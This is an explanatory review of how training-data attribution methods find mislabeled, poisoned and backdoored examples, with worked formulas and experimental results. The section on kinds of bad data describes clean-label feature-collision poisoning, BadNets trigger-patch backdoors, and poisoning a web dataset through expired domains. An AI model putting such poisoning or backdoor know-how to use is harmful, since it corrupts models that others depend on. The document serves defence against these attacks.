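# Finding mislabeled, poisoned and backdoored training examples with data attribution

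## What influence scores measure and what counts as bad training data

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to something a machine-learning model does. An image classifier, for instance, learns from thousands of photographs, each with a label such as "cat" or "dog". If some labels are wrong, or if someone has added doctored photographs, the model learns the fault too, and the trained model contains no record of which examples caused it. Attribution methods give each example an influence score, so a person looking for bad data can sort the examples by score and inspect the top of the list instead of the whole collection.

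The idea of influence comes from statistics. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) recounts that a single outlier can move an ordinary least-squares line by any amount, and early work on influence tried to find the point responsible. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the approach to neural networks. Many variants have followed, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes each by the behavior it explains, the unit of training data it scores (a word, a document or a whole source) and how it measures the link between the two. In the search for bad data, the unit is usually one training example, and the behavior is usually the model's loss on one chosen example.

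### Leaving one example out

The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For a classifier, it is near zero when the model gives the recorded label a high probability and large when that probability is low. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the average loss over the training examples.

The most direct way to measure influence is to delete an example and see what changes. Take a training example z and some other example z′. Train the model on all the data and note its loss on z′. Then remove z, train again from the start, and note the loss on z′ once more. The leave-one-out influence of z on z′ is

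(loss on z′ without z) − (loss on z′ with z)

If the loss on z′ is 0.30 with z in the training set and 0.45 without it, the influence is +0.15, and z was helping.

This definition is simple but rarely practical, because scoring n training examples takes n + 1 training runs, one on the full dataset and one for each example removed. CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images, would require 50,001 runs. Most organizations can't train the largest models even once.

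Randomness further increases the compute needed to measure influence by retraining. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models, and this variation can hide the effect of deleting one example. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's influence to within a standard deviation σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs, so halving the error takes about four times as many. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) includes this variation in the definition by aiming to predict how the distribution of model outputs over many training runs depends on the dataset.

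Scoring an example by the effect of deleting it also has a conceptual problem, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). If the training set holds two copies of a faulty photograph, deleting one changes almost nothing because the other remains. Both copies therefore score near zero, even though together they harm the model. This matters for deliberate attacks because an attacker may well insert many similar examples.

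### Gradients in place of retraining

The practical methods estimate influence from gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. The Hessian, written H, is a table of how the gradient changes as the parameters move, and it describes the curvature of the loss. The more sharply the loss curves in a direction, the more a small move away from the minimum in that direction raises the training loss.

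The influence function replaces deletion with a small change of weight. Suppose z counts for slightly more in the average training loss, by an amount ε. The parameters that minimize the average then shift a little, and calculus gives the rate of that shift as −H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. Deleting z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so deletion moves the parameters by roughly (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying by the gradient on z′ turns this movement into a change in the loss on z′:

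influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The factor 1/n is left out because it is the same for every training example and does not affect their order. The remaining expression is a dot product of two gradients (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) with the inverse Hessian in between. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an ordinary dot product in a stretched space, where flat directions count for more. They count for more because a single example can push the parameters a long way in a direction that barely changes the loss on the rest of the training data.

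For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, which makes it too large to invert. Koh and Liang instead approximate the vector H⁻¹∇L(z′) directly, once for each z′, and then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example.

The derivation also assumes that the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with one lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Deep networks generally satisfy neither condition. The usual fix, described in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), is to replace H with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant to its diagonal so that it can always be inverted. The resulting score may no longer be a good estimate of leave-one-out retraining. Hammoudeh and Lowd report an argument by Bae and colleagues that the score is closer to the effect of removing the example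 while keeping the model's predictions near their old values.

TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, starts from the training run that actually took place. Each time the model trains on z, its loss on z′ moves slightly up or down, and in the ideal version the influence of z is the sum of all the drops. For a small step the drop is approximately the learning rate (the size of the step) times the product of the two gradients. Replaying every step is impractical, so TracIn uses checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that engineers save at intervals during training:

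TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, z′)

Here wᵢ is the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate around that time. The formula has no Hessian and does not require training to have converged. Two copies of the same photograph both keep their full score. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most modern training adds momentum or adaptive step sizes.

TracIn and the influence function can disagree, even in sign. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a gradient of (2, −1) on z and (1, 1) on z′. With one checkpoint and a learning rate of 0.1, TracIn gives 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1, which means z is helpful for z′. If the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, the inverse Hessian multiplies the first entry of z's gradient by 0.25 and the second by 2. The influence function then gives 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which means z is harmful.

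Both scores share the weakness that a product of two gradients can be large either because they point the same way, which is the interesting case, or just because one is very long. Gradient lengths vary by orders of magnitude across a training set, and Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that a few unusual or wrongly predicted examples can therefore appear influential for every z′.

Publications also differ on the sign of the score. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign from the derivation, as do Zhu and Cangelosi, so in their work a positive score marks a harmful example. Mucsányi and colleagues drop it, reasoning that readers expect a high score for a helpful example. From here on, a positive score means that training on z lowers the loss on z′, and a negative score means that training on z raises it. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

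Even with the sign convention fixed, a score depends on the label in z′. Suppose a model calls a photograph of a dog "fish". If z′ is the photograph with the label "fish", the training examples that caused the mistake have positive influence, because they made that answer more likely. If z′ has the correct label, "dog", the same examples have negative influence.

### Self-influence and test influence

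Either formula also works when z and z′ are the same example. The result, self-influence, estimates how much worse the model would do on a training example if it had not trained on that example. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the same quantity memorization. For TracIn it is a sum of squared gradient lengths, so it cannot be negative. The influence function cannot give a negative self-influence either, as long as the Hessian is positive definite, so self-influence does not separate helpful examples from harmful ones. It is high for examples that the model had to learn individually because it could not predict them from the rest of the data, and mislabeled examples tend to be among these.

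Self-influence needs only the training set and the model. One pass gives a single ranking, which a reviewer can check from the top. However, the influence function can no longer reuse one H⁻¹∇L(z′) for all training examples. The vector is different for each example and has to be approximated separately, while TracIn only needs gradient lengths.

Test influence requires someone to choose z′ from outside the training set. One option is a known symptom, such as an input that the model got wrong, and the developer then looks for training examples with strongly positive influence on the wrong answer. Another is a validation set with labels that the developer trusts. A training example's influence on the whole set is the sum of its influences on the members, so the examples with the most negative totals do the most harm overall. Test influence can also help distinguish harmful examples from harmless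 ones with high self-influence, such as a rare but legitimate photograph.

### Kinds of bad training data

Some bad data is accidental. A random label error is an isolated mistake, such as an annotator labeling a photo of a cat "dog". A systematic label bias is a mistake that annotators repeat in the same direction, such as consistently choosing the longer of two chatbot answers regardless of content. Systematic bias is harder to detect because the biased labels are consistent with one another and look like a pattern worth learning, whereas a random error conflicts with the rest of the data.

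An outlier is an example whose input is unlike the rest of the data, such as a pencil sketch of a dog among thousands of photographs. Its label may be correct. Hammoudeh and Lowd list measurement error, a shift in where the data come from, and rarity among the causes. Deleting outliers without checking them is risky, since they may be the examples the model most needs.

Poisons are examples that somebody has inserted or altered on purpose. This can be cheap when developers collect data from the web. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a very large collection of web images, by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to. Some attackers want to make the model worse in general, while others want to cause one particular mistake and leave everything else intact so that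 nobody notices.

A clean-label poison is a poisoned training example whose label looks right to a human reviewer. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify one specific photograph of a dog as "fish". In a feature collision attack, the attacker very slightly changes the pixels of an ordinary fish picture, labeled "fish", until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the dog photograph. A reviewer still sees a correctly labeled fish, but a model trained on the altered picture tends to classify the dog photograph as "fish".

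A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the BadNets attack, as *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes it, the attacker puts a visible patch on some training images and gives them all a label of the attacker's choice, so the model learns to associate the patch with that label. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) points out that backdoors, unlike other poisoning, also require the attacker to add the trigger to the input at test time. The attack works on any input that carries the trigger, not just on one image. The categories overlap. For example, an attacker can plant a backdoor with clean-label examples by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the chosen class.

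### What the defender knows

In the hardest case, the defender has only the training set and the model. The defender can still compute self-influence and run statistical tests for examples that look out of place. Some methods for this case implicitly rely on the labels being correct. Han and colleagues cite a defense that flags an image when its label differs from those of its nearest neighbors. The assumption holds for clean-label poisons, but it gives the defense no advantage once an attacker also changes labels.

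A defender may instead have one observed failure, such as a user complaint or a prediction that makes no sense, and can apply test influence to it directly. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) assumes something slightly weaker, that the defender has a set of test inputs that seem worth analyzing but no clean validation data. For a backdoor, the failure must come from an input that contains the trigger, because the model behaves normally without it.

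The third possibility is a small dataset that somebody has checked. Among the defenses that Han and colleagues review, some assume 100 verified clean examples, several assume 1,000, and one assumes by default a fifth of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is 10,000 images. Checking is slow because clean-label poisons can't be spotted at a glance. It may also turn up examples that are definitely poisoned, and Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, uses these as well as the clean ones.

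A trusted validation set is more useful for finding accidental errors than careful attacks. Wrong labels can raise the loss on ordinary inputs, and a sum of test influences over those inputs can detect that. A targeted poison or a backdoor is designed to leave the loss on ordinary inputs nearly unchanged, so the same sum gives little reason to suspect it.

### Measuring detection

Researchers usually evaluate a detector by planting the bad examples themselves, so that they know which ones it should find. For example, a training set of 1,000 examples might contain 50 bad ones, and a reviewer might inspect the 100 with the highest scores.

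| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of the bad examples that the detector flagged, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of the flagged examples that are bad, here 40 of 100, or 40%. A reviewer who picked 100 examples at random would find about 5 bad ones, for a recall of 10% and a precision of 5%.

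Precision and recall both depend on how far down the ranking the reviewer goes, so Pruthi and colleagues report recall for every fraction of the ranking that could be checked. On real data, precision is easy to measure by checking the flagged examples, but recall is not, because nobody knows how many bad examples remain unflagged.

Two other measures each summarize the whole ranking in one number. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one. Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured at each bad example in the ranking. For example, the ranking bad, good, good, bad, good contains six pairs of one bad and one good example. The bad example ranks higher in four of them, so AUROC is 0.67. Precision is 1 at the first bad example and 2/4 at the second, so average precision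 is 0.75.

A random ranking gets an AUROC of about 0.5 on any dataset. Its average precision is roughly the share of examples that are bad, which is about 0.05 for the counts in the table. Precision falls as bad examples become rarer, even if AUROC stays the same. An average precision of 0.4 would be worse than chance if half the training set were bad, but very strong if only one example in a thousand were.

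## Flipped labels in spam, digit and photo datasets

Label errors are the easiest kind of bad data to study, because a researcher can create them by changing labels in a clean dataset. Most of these experiments rank the training examples by self-influence. A wrong label usually raises an example's self-influence, and a short calculation shows why.

### Why a wrong label scores high

The simplest case is least squares. The model predicts a number from a list of inputs x as the weighted sum wᵀx, and the loss is half the squared residual, where the residual r is the recorded value minus the prediction. The gradient of the loss is −r x. The Hessian of the average loss is XᵀX/n, where X is the table of all n training inputs. Putting both into the influence function, and restoring the factor 1/n, gives

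self-influence = r² · xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Statisticians call the second factor the leverage, h. It lies between 0 and 1 and is large when x points in a direction that few other examples cover. Self-influence in least squares is therefore the squared residual times the leverage.

Least squares also allows an exact check of the self-influence formula, because deleting an example changes its residual from r to r/(1 − h), where h is its leverage. Suppose a model fitted to the other examples would miss a wrongly recorded value by 10. If the example's leverage is 0.01, the model fitted to all the data misses the value by 9.9. The formula gives a self-influence of 0.98, and deleting the example would actually raise its loss by 0.995. The estimate is worst for the examples that the model has fitted most closely. With a leverage of 0.9, the model fitted to all the data misses the wrong value by only 1. Deleting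 the example would raise its loss by 49.5, but the formula gives 0.9.

Classifiers behave similarly. For logistic regression with two classes, the influence formula that Koh and Liang derive reduces to

self-influence = (1 − p)² · xᵀH⁻¹x

when both examples are the same. Here p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, so 1 − p takes the place of the residual and xᵀH⁻¹x takes the place of the leverage.

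In a deep network, researchers often compute scores from the last layer alone to save time. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features φ, and the last layer turns φ into a list of class probabilities q. Let y be the recorded label written as a list, with 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. If the loss is −log p, the gradient for the last layer's weights is the table of all products between the entries of q − y and the entries of φ. Pruthi and colleagues use this structure to speed up TracIn, since the dot product of two such tables splits into two much smaller ones:

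[(q − y) · (q′ − y′)] × [φ · φ′]

For an example paired with itself, the first bracket is the squared prediction error and the second is the squared length of the feature list. TracIn self-influence on the last layer is then

Σᵢ ηᵢ ‖qᵢ − y‖² ‖φᵢ‖²

with one term per checkpoint i. In a two-class model, the prediction is off by 1 − p on both classes, so the error term is 2(1 − p)².

| Example | p | Error term |
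|---|---|---|
| Correct label, well learned | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| Wrong label, not yet learned | 0.1 | 1.62 |
| Wrong label, memorized | 0.99 | 0.0002 |

The mislabeled example's error term is 324 times the clean example's before the network has learned the wrong label, but only 1/25 of it once the network has memorized that label. Ranking examples by a score from the final model alone would therefore put this label error near the bottom of the list.

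Including earlier checkpoints can correct this. Suppose p for the wrong label is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.99 at three checkpoints, while p for the clean example is 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. With equal learning rates and feature lengths, the error terms add up to 2.34 for the wrong label and 0.345 for the clean one. The sum ranks them correctly because the network took longer to fit the wrong label.

With more than two classes, the error term is (1 − p)² plus the squares of the probabilities of all the other classes. If p is 0.1 in a ten-class model, the term is 1.62 when the model puts the remaining 0.9 on a single class and 0.90 when it spreads the 0.9 evenly. An example therefore scores higher when the model confidently predicts a different class than when it is unsure. Since so much of the score depends on p, methods that use predicted probabilities directly, such as confident learning and training dynamics,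 are natural alternatives.

### The first experiments

Koh and Liang tested self-influence in 2017 on Enron1, a spam-filtering dataset of 4,147 training and 1,035 test emails. They flipped a random 10% of the training labels and trained a logistic regression model on word counts. They simulated a reviewer who checked training examples in ranked order and corrected every flipped label. Over 40 repetitions, each with a different set of flipped labels, the reviewer found the errors with fewer checks when examples were ranked by self-influence than when they were ordered randomly or by highest training loss.

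Training loss, −log p, depends only on p and ranks examples in the same order as (1 − p)². Any advantage of self-influence over training loss must therefore come from the leverage-like factor xᵀH⁻¹x, which is larger for emails with unusual combinations of words. The test also suited influence functions because regularized logistic regression has a strictly convex loss.

In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar test on photographs from CIFAR-10, using a 56-layer network, ResNet-56. They first trained a model on the correct labels, then changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class that model scored highest, rather than to a random one. For example, a cat that looked a little like a dog would be labeled "dog". Human annotators plausibly make mistakes of this kind, but the errors were still artificial.

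The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the altered training set of 50,000 images, so it had learned at least 4,800 of the 5,000 wrong labels. Its accuracy on test images fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. TracIn, applied to the last layer at every 30th checkpoint, placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of its ranking. More than 40% of the images in that first 20% were therefore mislabeled, compared with 10% for a random ranking and 50% for a perfect one. The influence function found less than half of the wrong labels in its first 20%, as did representer points, a method that refits the last layer and scores training examples by their weight in the result.

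The influence function used the curvature of the loss but only the final model, whereas TracIn used many checkpoints and no curvature. The checkpoints probably explain much of the difference in results, given how thoroughly the network had memorized the wrong labels, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of curvature.

The choice of checkpoints also matters. Using the 30th checkpoint put many mislabeled deer and frogs near the top of the ranking, while using the 150th put more trucks there, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. They advise against using the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates, and note that checkpoints after convergence add little because the gradients are tiny. Weighting the checkpoints equally instead of by learning rate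 gave similar results.

In the same test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a smaller network of 240,000 parameters, TracIn again found more errors than the other two methods. The small network made it practical to compute scores at every training step instead of only at checkpoints, which found the errors slightly faster. The network's accuracy on the altered training set was 89.94%, almost exactly the share of correct labels, so it had apparently learned few of the wrong ones. TracIn's advantage may therefore not depend on memorization alone.

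Influence functions were much slower than TracIn at this stage. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, sped them up by estimating the directions in which the loss curves most and ignoring the rest, so that inverting the Hessian only requires dividing by a short list of numbers. They tested the method on a tenth of MNIST with 20% of the labels randomly changed, and on models of up to 300 million parameters. They report that it is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than the approximation used by Koh and Liang and about 10 times faster than TracIn, with similar or better accuracy. They also warn against using only the last layer, citing Feldman and Zhang's finding that this can give different influence estimates from the full model.

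### Errors that self-influence misses

These tests spread the errors over many classes and used noise rates of 10% or 20%. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, varied the spread of errors across classes and the noise rate, and added unusual inputs. They used three image datasets and three tabular datasets, planted the faults themselves and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They computed all scores with TracIn on the last layer.

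They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and assumed that the number of faulty examples was known. If a reviewer flags exactly that many examples, precision, recall and F1 are all equal. In practice the number is unknown, so a reviewer would also have to decide how many examples to flag.

Self-influence was the best of four scores at finding uniform label noise, where every wrong class is equally likely. Its performance fell as the noise rate dropped from 30% to 1%, partly because precision usually falls when errors are rarer. Self-influence also did substantially worse when all the errors were in one class, especially for models trained from scratch. Errors in one class are fewer in total, and if they all have the same wrong label, they act like a systematic bias.

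None of the four scores reliably found unusual inputs. In one test, Myrtakis and colleagues added stripes to some images or changed their brightness. In another, they inserted a cluster of images from a different dataset, such as pictures of clothing among handwritten digits, and gave them all one of the existing labels. The network classified the clothing with 100% accuracy. The failure to find these images fits the formula for self-influence. Clothing looks nothing like digits, so the network can easily learn to give all of it the same label, and once p is close to 1, the error term is close to zero. High self-influence mostly indicates that an example's label conflicts with those of similar examples, and the label "7" on a striped "7" conflicts little with them.

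Myrtakis and colleagues made one class in the tabular data rare by deleting most of its examples, and the model then misclassified almost all of the remaining ones. Self-influence found these examples in a dataset with two classes, but its F1 score was close to zero in the two datasets with more classes. The error term should stay high for examples that the model never learns, so the formula alone doesn't explain the failure. Self-influence may have failed because the model also misclassified many ordinary examples, which then ranked near the top too.

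Computing self-influence separately for each epoch (one pass through the training data) helped find the rare examples. On one of the two multi-class datasets, self-influence after the first epoch identified all of them, and on the other its F1 started at about 0.6. Summing over all epochs had hidden this early signal. Using more checkpoints is therefore not always better, and the most useful ones depend on the kind of fault.

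### Cancellation and test influence

The other three scores in that comparison used a validation set with correct labels. The plain sum of a training example's influences on all the validation examples did worst of the four, because positive and negative influences cancel. For example, training on a photograph of a dog labeled "cat" makes the model more likely to answer "cat", which raises the loss on dogs and lowers it on cats. If the photograph's influence is −0.5 on each of 40 dogs and +0.4 on each of 50 cats, the total is zero, and the mislabeled photograph looks harmless.

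Averaging the absolute values avoids cancellation and gives about 0.44 in this example, but it discards the sign, so a very helpful training example can score as high as a very harmful one. A third score, which added up influences class by class, still did not beat self-influence. Myrtakis and colleagues suggest adding up positive and negative influences separately.

Another way to limit cancellation is to be selective about the test examples. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, average test influence over only the test images the model got wrong. They study labeling bias, where annotators mislabel one group more often than others. Such errors resemble the one-class errors on which self-influence did poorly.

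Their first dataset contained only the fours and nines from MNIST. They changed the labels of 20% of the nines, about 1,190 images, to "4" and trained a small network. They used only the diagonal of the Hessian, which ignores interactions between parameters but is quick to compute and invert. Because all the planted errors label nines as fours, most of the model's mistakes on test images are probably also nines classified as fours, and a mislabeled nine would then have a harmful influence on nearly all of them. At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90% of the changed labels and 0.40% of the others, which works out to a precision of about 96% with these class sizes.

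The second dataset was CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs, and Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. They used ResNet18, a network with 11 million parameters, and computed influence from its last layer. X-rays with changed labels again tended to have more harmful scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the unchanged ones. In one example, three of the ten most harmful X-rays for a misclassified image had changed labels, and others had odd patterns or artifacts.

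Three out of ten is more than chance, since fewer than 20% of the training labels were wrong, but a single list of ten is weak evidence. The study suggests the model may not have learned the X-rays well enough and the last layer may be a poor substitute for the whole network. It also changed the dataset, the model and the Hessian approximation at once, so it can't show which change weakened the result. Both tests used artificial errors, and real labeling bias may be harder to find if annotators mostly mislabel ambiguous scans.

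### Scores that change between training runs

Randomness in training also makes influence scores unstable. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. The first of these images received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Over several runs, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (a method based on compressed gradients from several models) each selected noticeably different sets of influential examples from one run to the next.

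Averaging over runs makes the scores more stable, but the average alone is not enough to decide which examples matter most. Panda and colleagues describe two hypothetical examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average effects are the same, but somebody who plans to retrain once should remove the first, while somebody who can retrain many times and keep the best model might prefer to remove the second.

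The f-INE method treats influence as a statistical test of how easily an observer could tell whether training included a given example. After each epoch of a single training run, it computes the average product between the gradient on a test example and the gradients on a random batch that includes the training example, then does the same for a batch without it. It also subtracts a baseline, taken from a second model trained alongside the first, to make measurements from successive epochs less dependent on one another.

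The result is two collections of numbers, one with the example and one without. A threshold between them gives a simple rule for guessing which collection a number came from. If α and β are the rates of the two possible mistakes, the influence score is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If both error rates are 50%, the rule is no better than guessing and μ is 0. If both are 16%, μ is about 2, as if the collections were two bell curves with centers two standard deviations apart. The method tries many thresholds and keeps the μ of largest magnitude. Its computing cost grows with the size of the data and model in the same way as TracIn's.

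To test f-INE on label errors, Panda and colleagues randomly mislabeled 20% of MNIST and ranked the examples by self-influence. On average, f-INE did 13.85% better than TRAK and 3.83% better than influence functions, but only 0.05% better than TracIn. Its main advantage in this test was a smoother recall curve rather than more errors found. It did better than a TracIn variant at finding poisoned instructions for a language model. The near tie on MNIST is compatible with TracIn's instability, because the scores of individual examples can change between runs while most of the wrong labels stay near the top. This instability matters less to a reviewer who wants to find many errors than to one deciding whether to delete a particular example.

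### When the model has memorized the wrong labels

Influence functions were only slightly behind in that test, but they did barely better than chance in another experiment. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) took 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, assigned 20% of them to random classes and trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs. A reviewer using the influence function's self-influence ranking would have had to check about 75% of the images to find 80% of the errors, compared with about 80% when checking at random. Reversing the ranking did not help.

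Ko and colleagues explain that self-influence measures the size of a gradient, and that the gradient on a mislabeled image can be smaller than the gradient on a clean one. This is expected if the network has memorized the wrong label, because the error term is then small. They do not give the network's training accuracy, but a network of this size can easily memorize 2,000 images in 100 epochs.

Their own method, Forward-INF, estimates how training on chosen examples z′ changes the loss on a training example z, rather than how training on z changes the loss on z′. For the influence function and TracIn, the two quantities are equal because both formulas are symmetric. The reversal saves time because the method computes gradients only for the chosen examples. It takes a few steps that increase the loss on them, then measures how much the loss on every training example has changed, which requires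 no further gradients. To estimate self-influence, it uses the training set itself as the chosen examples. The loss should change more for an image with a memorized wrong label than for a clean image, whose prediction is supported by similar images with the same label.

Forward-INF found over 80% of the mislabeled images in the first 300 checked. Since 80% of 400 is 320, this is possible only if some of the 400 randomly relabeled images received their original class again. If one in ten did, about 360 labels were wrong, and nearly all of the first 300 images must have been mislabeled. This result comes from one small dataset with random errors, so it is little evidence of how well Forward-INF finds subtler mistakes.

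In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the errors. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, instead use CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two photo datasets whose labels include human annotators' mistakes. They assume a clean validation set and look for training examples that harm the model's performance on it. During training, detection performance rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the validation set. By the time the model had converged on the noisy labels, TracIn and the influence function had become ineffective.

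Their solution is to continue training the model on the clean validation set before computing any scores. They look for a flat minimum, a point where the validation loss is low and stays low if the parameters move slightly. The usual test influence does not work there, because the average gradient on the validation set is close to zero at any minimum, and the scores shrink with it. They therefore use a second-order term, which gives

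score(z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H_val⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss. The score is always positive, and a high value marks a suspicious example. The formula has the same form as self-influence but uses a different model and Hessian. A plausible reason it works is that training on clean labels moves the model's predictions away from wrong labels it had memorized, so the gradients of those mislabeled examples grow.

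The AUROC values below compare it with other methods. "Majority" labels combine the votes of several annotators, and "worst" labels are the noisiest set for CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, majority | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, final model | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Influence function, best checkpoint | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| TracIn | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
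| GEX | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Flat validation minima | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

GEX, the strongest competitor, estimates influence from several fine-tuned versions of the model. It had a higher average precision on CIFAR-100N, 0.89 against 0.85, but needed 32 rounds of fine-tuning. With one round, its average precision fell to 0.84.

The influence function and TracIn do much worse on these human mistakes than early experiments with artificial errors might suggest. Choosing a better checkpoint helps on CIFAR-10N but not on CIFAR-100N. In a separate test on the "worst" labels, the ordinary influence function had an AUROC of only 0.42 on the model tuned to the validation set, so tuning alone was not enough. The main comparison includes only influence methods, but the tuned model has learned from clean labels, so its loss on each training example might be enough to find many of the same errors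 without any influence calculation.

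## Influence scores against cheaper detectors on real annotation mistakes

Several detectors avoid gradients and use only the class probabilities that a model computes anyway. Like self-influence, they rely on the model usually taking longer to fit a wrong label than a correct one. Influence scores are therefore worth the extra computation only if they find errors that the simpler detectors miss.

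### Detectors that use only the model's outputs

The simplest detector ranks training examples by their loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. It needs one pass through the data and no gradients, but unlike self-influence, the loss does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability. If p is 0.1 in a ten-class model, the loss is 2.30 whether the model assigns 0.8 to one other class or 0.1 to each of the other nine.

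The margin distinguishes these two situations. Before computing probabilities, a network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The margin is the logit of the recorded class minus the highest logit among the other classes, so a negative margin means the model predicts another class. In the example, the margin is −2.08 with the single strong alternative and 0 with the even spread.

Loss and margin become less useful once the network has memorized the wrong labels. Several methods therefore use training dynamics, the records of the model's predictions on each example during training. Dataset cartography averages p over the epochs, and the area under the margin averages the margin. These averages, like TracIn's checkpoints, include the period before the network memorized a wrong label. A forgetting event occurs when the network stops predicting a label it had learned, and frequent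 forgetting marks an example as difficult and possibly mislabeled.

The area under the margin also needs a cutoff. Pleiss and colleagues, who proposed the method, obtain one by mislabeling some examples on purpose. In a ten-class dataset, they would move a random subset of images to an invented eleventh class. No image belongs there, so the average margins of these threshold samples show what to expect from mislabeled images in that training run. An ordinary image with an equally low average is suspicious. The threshold samples lose their original labels, so checking those labels takes a second run with a different subset.

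George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* that this cutoff assumes the planted errors resemble the real ones. The images in the invented class have nothing in common, whereas annotators' mistakes often follow a pattern that a network can learn.

### Confident learning with three classes

Confident learning avoids memorization by scoring each example with a model that did not train on it. An engineer might split the dataset into four parts and train four models, each on three of the parts. Each model then predicts the labels of the part it has not seen. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes the remaining steps, which need no further training. Suppose the held-out predictions for nine images are as follows.

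| Image | Recorded label | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Cat | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Cat | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Dog | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Dog | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 6 | Dog | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 7 | Fox | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 8 | Fox | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 9 | Fox | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The threshold for each class is the average probability of that class among the images recorded as that class. For cats this is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.10)/3 = 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.65 for dogs and 0.50 for foxes. An image counts as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class exceeds the class's threshold. If an image exceeds more than one threshold, its likely label is whichever of those classes has the highest probability. The result is a matrix of recorded labels against likely labels.

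| Recorded label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Likely fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fox | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The entries off the diagonal are the suspected errors. Image 3 is probably a dog and image 6 is probably a fox. Image 9 is left out of the matrix because it doesn't exceed any threshold, even though the model's top prediction for it is "dog" with a probability of 0.60. Image 6 counts as a fox with a probability of only 0.55 because the model is generally less sure about foxes, which makes the fox threshold lower.

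To estimate the number of errors, the method scales each row so that it sums to the number of images with that recorded label. The fox row then totals 3, and the method estimates two errors among the nine labels. If 800 of 1,000 recorded foxes in a larger dataset entered the matrix, 40 of them as likely dogs, the method would estimate that 50 of the 1,000 were dogs.

One variant of confident learning flags every image off the diagonal. Another estimates the number of errors in each recorded class and flags that many images from the class, starting with the lowest p. Both variants flag images 3 and 6. A reviewer who checked every image whose held-out prediction differs from its label would also check image 9.

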